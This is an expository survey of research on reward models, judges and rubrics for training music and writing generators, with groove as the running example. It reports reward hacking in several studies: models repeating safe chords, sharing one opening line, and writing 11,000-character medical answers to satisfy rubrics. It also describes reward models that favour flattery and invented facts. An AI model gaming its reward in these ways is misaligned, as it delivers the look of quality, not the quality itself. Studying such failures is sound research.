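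Judges that reasoned before choosing imitated the reference judge more accurately than judges that answered immediately, but they were usually worse for training. A developer who chose a judge by its test accuracy would therefore often have chosen the wrong one. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating. With one reasoning judge, the writing model's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writing model trained with an off-the-shelf judge had reached by that point. An earlier version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better writing model than a later version with 82.3%.

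Stories could receive high ratings even when they lacked variety. In one run with an immediate judge, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line at the point where the reference judge rated them highest. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others begin identically, so its score does not measure variety across outputs.

No people judged these stories. Another language model, the reference judge, compared stories from writing models trained with judges that answer immediately and with judges that reason first. It preferred the stories from the first group in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The reference judge answers immediately, so it may have favoured writing models trained with judges like itself. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the difference may not be due to reasoning.

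### A consistency score for music

In music, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FLOWDPO*, tuned generators on three automatic scores. One measured how well a clip fitted its text prompt, another measured production quality, and the third, which they used as their measure of musicality, was meant to capture consistency. For this score, they trained a network on music and grouped its internal representations into 1,024 types of sound. The consistency score is

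$$\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_T}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of moments in the clip and $q_t$ is the probability of the most likely sound type at moment $t$. A clip scores highly when, at most moments, one type is much more likely than the others.

Silence and noise also tended to score highly, so the researchers had to set an upper limit on the score. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and built training pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three scores.

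Generators tuned on the consistency score kept a steadier tempo. The researchers estimated the tempo in each 3.3-second stretch of a clip and calculated the standard deviation of these estimates. For the larger generator, it fell from 8.01 to 6.11 beats per minute. When they instead tuned a smaller generator on a prediction of how much people would enjoy the music, it rose from 7.77 to 8.19.

People also preferred the results. Annotators compared 100 pairs of clips from the larger generator before and after tuning, with five judgments per pair. The tuned version's wins exceeded its losses by 17 percentage points (±10) on musicality and by 43 points on audio quality. Tuning also moved the clips further from a reference collection of music (from 4.96 to 11.26 on a standard distance measure), much as happened with some clips when Kim and colleagues optimised against TuneJury.

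The crude proxy succeeded, but this does not show that the generators learned groove. The annotators judged musicality by which clip was more pleasing, interesting and creative, and were not asked about the urge to move. Tempo estimates over several seconds also do not measure microtiming. Steadier music did not seem to make funk worse, though. The preference for the tuned version averaged 0.63 for funk and 0.22 overall, on a scale from −2 to 2.

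### Repetitive chords in live accompaniment

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a system to add chords to a melody as someone plays it. They mainly rewarded coherence, which they measured with networks that had learned which melodies and chords belong together. A few safe chords fit many melodies, so the system could score well by repeating them.

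To counter this, the researchers added adversarial training. A second network learned to distinguish the system's chord sequences from those in real songs, and the system received extra reward for sequences that the network classified as real. The second network kept learning as the system trained, which made it harder for the system to continue exploiting the same weakness.

| Chords from | Share of melody that fits the chord | Variety of chord sequences |
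|---|---|---|
| System trained only to imitate songs | 36.8% | 29.5 |
| System then trained for coherence | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| System trained for coherence, with adversarial training | 49.7% | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 |

The variety figure is roughly the number of distinct patterns among the sequences. Training for coherence alone reduced it by nearly a third, and adversarial training restored most of the lost variety without making the chords fit worse.

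The researchers also penalised the system for moving too far from a reference model, a common protection against overoptimisation. They found this insufficient, although they gave the penalty a small weight. A set of simple rules also mattered, because without them the system learned to produce sequences that did not follow the required format.

Twelve experienced musicians played with the adversarially trained system and with an earlier one trained for coherence. They rated the new system significantly higher for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The earlier system had learned from fewer songs, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

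Adversarial training is attractive for qualities that people can't describe, because it needs examples of good music rather than a definition of variety. But resemblance to existing songs is also a proxy. When the researchers doubled the weight on resemblance, the share of the melody that fitted the chords fell to 45.6%, and variety fell slightly. The system also placed every note on a sixteenth-note grid, so it could not have learned microtiming from the real songs.

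### When a proxy is good enough

A common reply to these problems is that a score doesn't have to equal the quality, as long as developers stop optimising before the two diverge. The tuned music generators support this reply, and so does the arithmetic in the example without noise, where picking the best of 16 clips by score gave 60% of the improvement that perfect judgment would have given.

Stopping too early also means losing some of the possible improvement. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the original writing model, the weakest penalty led to the highest peak rating from the reference judge, at 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest penalty. A developer who kept the strongest penalty as a precaution would have lost most of the improvement.

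The right stopping point depends on the system as well as on the score, and training may need to stop earlier for a more capable system. With reasoning judges of the same size, the largest writing model peaked after about 130 training steps and a model half its size after about 320. The two smallest models were still near their best when the measurements ended at around 460 steps.

Developers can also optimise more cautiously. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, a method that sets how cautiously to choose among outputs by estimating how heavy the tail of the scores is. But a heavy tail may come from outstanding outputs as well as from errors. To tell these apart, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

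Experiments can use a larger model for this, but a developer who cares about groove needs listeners. At regular intervals during training, the developer could play them the highest-scoring clips alongside clips from the original system, and stop training when they no longer hear more groove in the new ones. Random clips would be a poor test, because the errors that matter most are among the highest scores. Listeners can compare the clips without explaining their choices. They should also hear many clips from the same system, because they can't tell from a single pair that all its clips sound alike.

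## Does it help to put the judgment into words?

A written rubric shows developers what to change, which a choice between two clips does not. If a music generator keeps losing points on one criterion, its developers can read that criterion, decide whether they agree with it, and rewrite it if they don't. They can also apply the rubric to thousands of new clips without asking anyone to listen again.

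### What rubrics improve

*Rubrics as Rewards* tested whether a model learns better when its answers are graded against criteria than when they are given an overall mark. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical questions, and varied the information given to the model that graded its answers. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria from physicians.

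| What the grader had during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric from a language model | 32.0% |
| A rubric from a language model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric from physicians | 34.8% |

A rubric raised the score by 8 points, but so did a reference answer without a rubric. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from its information about the right answer, which has no obvious equivalent for groove. HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it favours models that have learned to satisfy rubrics. In a related experiment, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well than criteria specific to each question.

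Criteria also help a little with style. On WritingPreferenceBench, which leaves out texts with serious errors, the best method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) learned to write rubrics and used them to pick the text people preferred 63.2% of the time. Claude 4 Opus, an older model, scored 61.0% without rubrics.

Developers can read rubrics, so they can repair them. According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), rubrics written by language models often omit important qualities, combine several in one criterion, repeat criteria or reward the opposite of what people prefer. Splitting broad criteria and filtering out bad ones raised accuracy by up to 17.7 points on one benchmark for model judges.

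### When experts describe their own criteria

All of this assumes that the words capture the judgment. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave plausible reasons that were wrong, and true reasons can still be incomplete. Spangher and colleagues found an articulability gap in seven creative fields, meaning that a model trained directly on the works and people's judgments predicted preferences better than one limited to criteria stated in words or code.

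*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' own descriptions of how they judge help a model imitate them. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background and criteria, and explained their scores for some example proposals.

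The researchers used this material to adapt a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to each expert through model editing, which makes targeted changes to a trained model's parameters. The table gives the average across the nine experts.

| Information about the expert | Scores matched exactly | Experts better / same / worse than with background only |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 29.4% | |
| Background and criteria | 26.3% | 1 / 1 / 7 |
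| Background, criteria and explanations | 24.3% | 1 / 1 / 7 |

Adding criteria improved the match by 2 points for one expert and lowered it for the other seven. One of those drops was 13 points. The other six were each under 5 points, which, judging from the percentages, probably amounted to only a few scores. If criteria made no difference on average, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still occur about 7% of the time.

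The accuracy measure was also strict, because a prediction one point off counted as wrong. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, they repeated only 37.5% of their own scores and changed the rest by one point. That figure may come from as few as eight scores, but it suggests that even a perfect imitation of an expert would often be marked wrong.

The experts also answered the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described criteria they had not used. Model editing was developed mainly for inserting facts, so it may handle long descriptions badly. Putting the criteria in the model's prompt would have been a fairer test of the words themselves, but Lin and colleagues don't report trying this. The study shows that adding an expert's account can fail to help, but it doesn't show that the account was false.

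People can also apply the same words differently. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced their disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Finding a rubric that reproduces the choices

Developers can instead collect people's choices without asking for reasons, then look for criteria that fit those choices. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for systems that generate images and other media. It condenses examples of people's preferences into one general rubric for judging and training.

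OpenAI's ARGO method starts from an existing reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a search with four repeating steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. A second model, which stays the same throughout, uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to write rubrics whose verdicts match the reward model's.
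4. The instructions for the next batch include feedback on what worked and what didn't.

To measure the match, the researchers compare probabilities. If the reward model gives answer A a probability $p$ of winning and the judge gives it $q$, the mismatch is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The search minimises the average mismatch over many pairs. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance, the mismatch is zero when the judge also gives it 80%, 0.19 when the judge gives it 50% and 0.83 when the judge gives it 20%. The judge therefore has to match the strength of the reward model's preference as well as its preferred answer.

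Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on reward models for two groups of raters: people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The ordinary users' rubric rewarded concrete results such as code and lists, even with "minor inaccuracies", and confident answers that accept the user's assumptions. The experts' rubric rewarded accuracy, short refusals and doing only what the user asked. A developer who read the first rubric would have a specific reason to worry that training on that reward model's scores would encourage flattery and invented facts.

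For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. But this difference doesn't show that the first set of rubrics agrees better with people. The researchers don't say which labels they used to test the second set. If they used the reward model's labels for both, the first set had an advantage. If they used the users' own choices for the second set, those would have been harder to predict because they are noisier.

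The 76% also means the rubrics failed to reproduce about a quarter of the reward model's choices. Some of those may have been close calls, and the judge may have misapplied some criteria. Others may have depended on something hard to state.

ARGO also revealed a problem with a reward model for web pages. Raters had compared pages with the same content and different designs, and the rubric for the resulting model ranked layout and typography above usability. In one example, the model scored the better-looking page higher even though its buttons were broken. The model may have learned the raters' judgments correctly, since they were comparing appearance. But a developer might use its score as a measure of the whole page, and the rubric makes that mistake easier to notice.

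A rubric that predicts a reward model's choices may still describe a proxy for what drives those choices, so a developer would need to check its criteria with minimal pairs. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric would remove the behaviour.

### When a system trains on the rubric

A rubric is a proxy, and systems can exploit it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical rubrics and then had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

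The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics that the researchers analysed went to things an answer should contain, and 9% to correctness or things it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. A rubric for groove would probably have the same bias, since "has syncopation" is easier to write than a list of everything that can make syncopation sound awkward.

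*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames part of the problem on adding up points. Suppose a groove rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. A track with a badly mistimed snare might satisfy the other nine and score 90%, although the snare ruins it. The paper's alternative puts related criteria into groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets all of them:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

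Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. If the snare's timing is in a group with three other rhythm criteria, the track scores 60%. The full method also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

| Model | Medical rubric score | Score on separate criteria from physicians |
|---|---|---|
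| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with the full grouping method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method did better, but its answers still scored well below those of the untrained model. When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on added-up points wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

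For writing, by contrast, two judges without a rubric preferred the rubric-trained model's output in almost every comparison. However, the judges in both papers were language models, so people might disagree with them. A judge biased toward polish could easily prefer writing that a rubric has made more polished.

### A rubric for music

In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train music generators without collecting human preferences. Language models that accept audio rated each clip from 0 to 10 on seven qualities, and the reward was a weighted average of these ratings. "Rhythm and groove" counted for 10%, and matching the text prompt for 25%.

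The groove criterion shows how a doubtful theory can get into a rubric, even one that many musicians would agree with. It gives 5 points for "mostly stable but unremarkable or mechanical timing" and 8 for a strong groove or "convincing expressive timing". But listeners in Senn's 2016 experiment gave fully quantised funk and swing high ratings for the urge to move. A grader that took "mechanical" to mean quantised would mark down music that people find groovy.

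Wang and colleagues checked the results with three automatic measures: how well a clip matched its prompt, a prediction of musicians' ratings, and a prediction of audio quality. When they trained a small generator on any one of these measures, at least one of the others fell. Training on the rubric raised all three, though only slightly.

With a larger generator and a different training method, the results depended on which model did the rating. One rater, Music Flamingo, gave all seven qualities in the rubric the same score for more than 98% of clips when it rated them together, so the reward contained only one overall impression. After training, all three automatic measures fell, while Music Flamingo's own ratings rose. The automatic measures improved when the researchers had Music Flamingo rate each quality separately. Training with another rater greatly increased predicted quality but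 made the music match its prompts much less well.

The best version used Qwen3-Omni as the rater, again with one question per quality. Seven listeners preferred its clips to the untrained generator's in 36 of 52 judgments (69%). The reported p-value of 0.008 treats every judgment as independent. The reported confidence interval, which allows for differences between listeners and prompts, runs from 48% to 89%, so it just includes 50%, which would mean no preference. The listeners chose the clip they preferred overall and were not asked about groove.

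The researchers also compared rubrics with direct measurement for tempo, key and instruments. They trained the same generator either on Qwen3-Omni's ratings or on the output of software that measures each attribute.

| Attribute | Before training | Best with rubric | Best with direct measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo (1 means every clip is within 5 beats per minute) | 0.27–0.28 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
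| Key (share of clips in the requested key) | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Instruments (higher means the requested ones stand out more) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Direct measurement had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested with the same software. Even so, better wording would probably not have fixed the rubric's failure on key, because before training, Qwen3-Omni's ratings didn't distinguish clips in the right key from clips in the wrong one. The rubric score still rose during training for all three attributes.

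Wang and colleagues conclude that rubrics suit qualities that are hard to measure, while direct measurement is better where it is possible. They have good evidence for the second claim, but to support the first they would also need to compare the rubric with a reward model trained on people's choices between clips. Part of groove may be measurable. Software can detect a 30-millisecond downbeat delay, so a developer who wanted that delay in swing could reward it directly instead of hoping that a model would detect it and associate it with the word "groove".

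### Choices without explanations

Developers can also get better judgments without asking raters for reasons. If they do want reasons, they should ask for them after the rater has chosen, because explaining first can change the preference, as it did in the jam study.

Researchers can ask raters for comparisons instead of ratings. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, whereas choosing between two texts comes more naturally. Two findings offer some indirect support. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which mathematicians agreed on which proofs were beautiful but disagreed when they rated proofs one at a time, and some of Ghafouri's raters gave identical answers very different scores. Neither finding shows how much more reliable comparisons are. To measure that, a researcher could have the same listeners rate and compare the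 same recordings, then repeat both tasks a few weeks later.

Another option is to use judgments that people have already made for their own purposes. Spangher and colleagues collected 317 million of these, including prizes, votes on stories and decisions to accept papers. This avoids making people invent opinions for a researcher, but such judgments contain proxies too. For votes on Reddit stories, correcting for irrelevant features lowered the accuracy of a model trained directly on the texts from 0.79 to about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

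Expert raters can agree with one another more than other readers do. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare pairs of short passages imitating famous authors. Each unlabeled pair contained one passage by a trained writer and one by an AI model. When the models had worked from a prompt, agreement about quality was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the other readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

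The experts may have noticed more, or their courses may have taught them the same tastes. They also wrote the human passages, though none judged their own. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, since the designers in Zhu's study agreed only weakly. The experts usually preferred the human writing, while the other readers leaned towards the AI's, so a system trained on experts' choices will probably suit experts more than other readers.

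Recording how much people move may not be a good substitute for asking them about groove. In Kilchenmann and Senn's experiment, head movement was a poor guide to the rated urge to move, perhaps because people also move to find the beat. If so, a model trained on movement could learn to make the beat hard to find. Developers could record both movement and choices, and look closely at the clips where the two conflict.

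### Learning from examples and edits

A model can learn a style from examples without anyone describing it. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI passage for writing quality. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| How the AI learned the style | Expert readers | Other readers |
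|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions and a few examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

The prompted models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, among others, which are all old now, so current models may need less help. Still, fine-tuning moved the experts from clearly preferring the human passages to slightly preferring the AI ones, and nobody had to write down what made each author's prose distinctive. It also removed some habits that expert readers had disliked, such as clichés. The passages were at most 450 words long, so the result may not extend to whole stories, and it depended on having a large body of work by one author. A developer could fine-tune a music generator on one drummer's recordings in the same way, but it would learn that drummer's habits along with the groove.

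Lin's results point in the same direction. Fine-tuning on an expert's scored proposals, without any criteria, matched 33% of scores on average, compared with 26% for model editing with criteria. The methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using examples instead of words. In a separate test of model editing, a single scored proposal raised accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which proposal the researchers used.

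People's corrections are another source of examples. A producer who moves a snare until it feels right creates two versions of one recording and shows which is better, without having to say why. The two versions are close to a minimal pair, like the edited summaries in Stiennon's study. But an editor can share a mistaken theory too, so a developer should have other listeners compare the versions without telling them which one was edited.

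### Combining a checklist with a learned score

Written criteria work best for requirements that a rater can check, and a system can learn the rest from raters' choices. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for writing on 200,000 human comparisons and used a second model to check whether each text followed explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

The researchers generated several texts for each prompt and scored them with the reward model. They then subtracted a penalty from every text that broke an instruction, large enough to put it below the group's average. For $n$ texts with scores $r_i$, of which $k$ break an instruction, the penalty must be at least

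$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the texts that break an instruction and $\gamma$ is how far below the average they must fall. Suppose three texts have scores that add up to 19, and the one with a score of 8 exceeds the word limit. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is 4. The long text drops to 4, the average drops to 5, and training makes texts like it less likely, however well written they are.

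These are the results for a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Training signal | Wins against answers chosen by experts | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Learned writing score only | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Checklist only | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Simple average of the two | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| Learned score with the penalty | 11.6% | 86.7% |

A language model decided which texts won, but human experts also preferred the combined method's writing in about 73% of comparisons. Some of the improvement came from a separate change that discarded uninformative groups of texts. Without that change, the combined method won 9.3% of the time, still more than the alternatives.

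*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a related study in which combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. A music developer could similarly use software to check tempo and length, and a learned score to judge groove. The learned score would still have all the weaknesses of its training data, and the software checks would protect only against the failures that somebody had listed.

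### Leaving the final choice to people

Spangher and colleagues suggest leaving the judgment to people when a system can't learn a quality well enough. They call the proposal speculative and did not test it, but simple arithmetic shows why it could be worth the effort.

Suppose, as before, that a developer generates 16 clips and gives each a score, and the scores correlate with groove at 0.6. The highest-scoring clip has an expected groove of 1.06 standard deviations above average. If a listener who judges groove perfectly hears only the four highest-scoring clips and picks the best, the expected groove rises to about 1.6. Hearing all 16 would raise it to 1.77, so the listener gets most of the benefit by hearing a quarter of the clips.

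Real listeners make mistakes. If the listener's impression of a clip also correlates with its groove at only 0.6, choosing from the four gives about 1.2, not much better than using the score alone. Several listeners voting independently would do better. But even one inattentive listener would reject a burst of noise that the reward model had ranked first.
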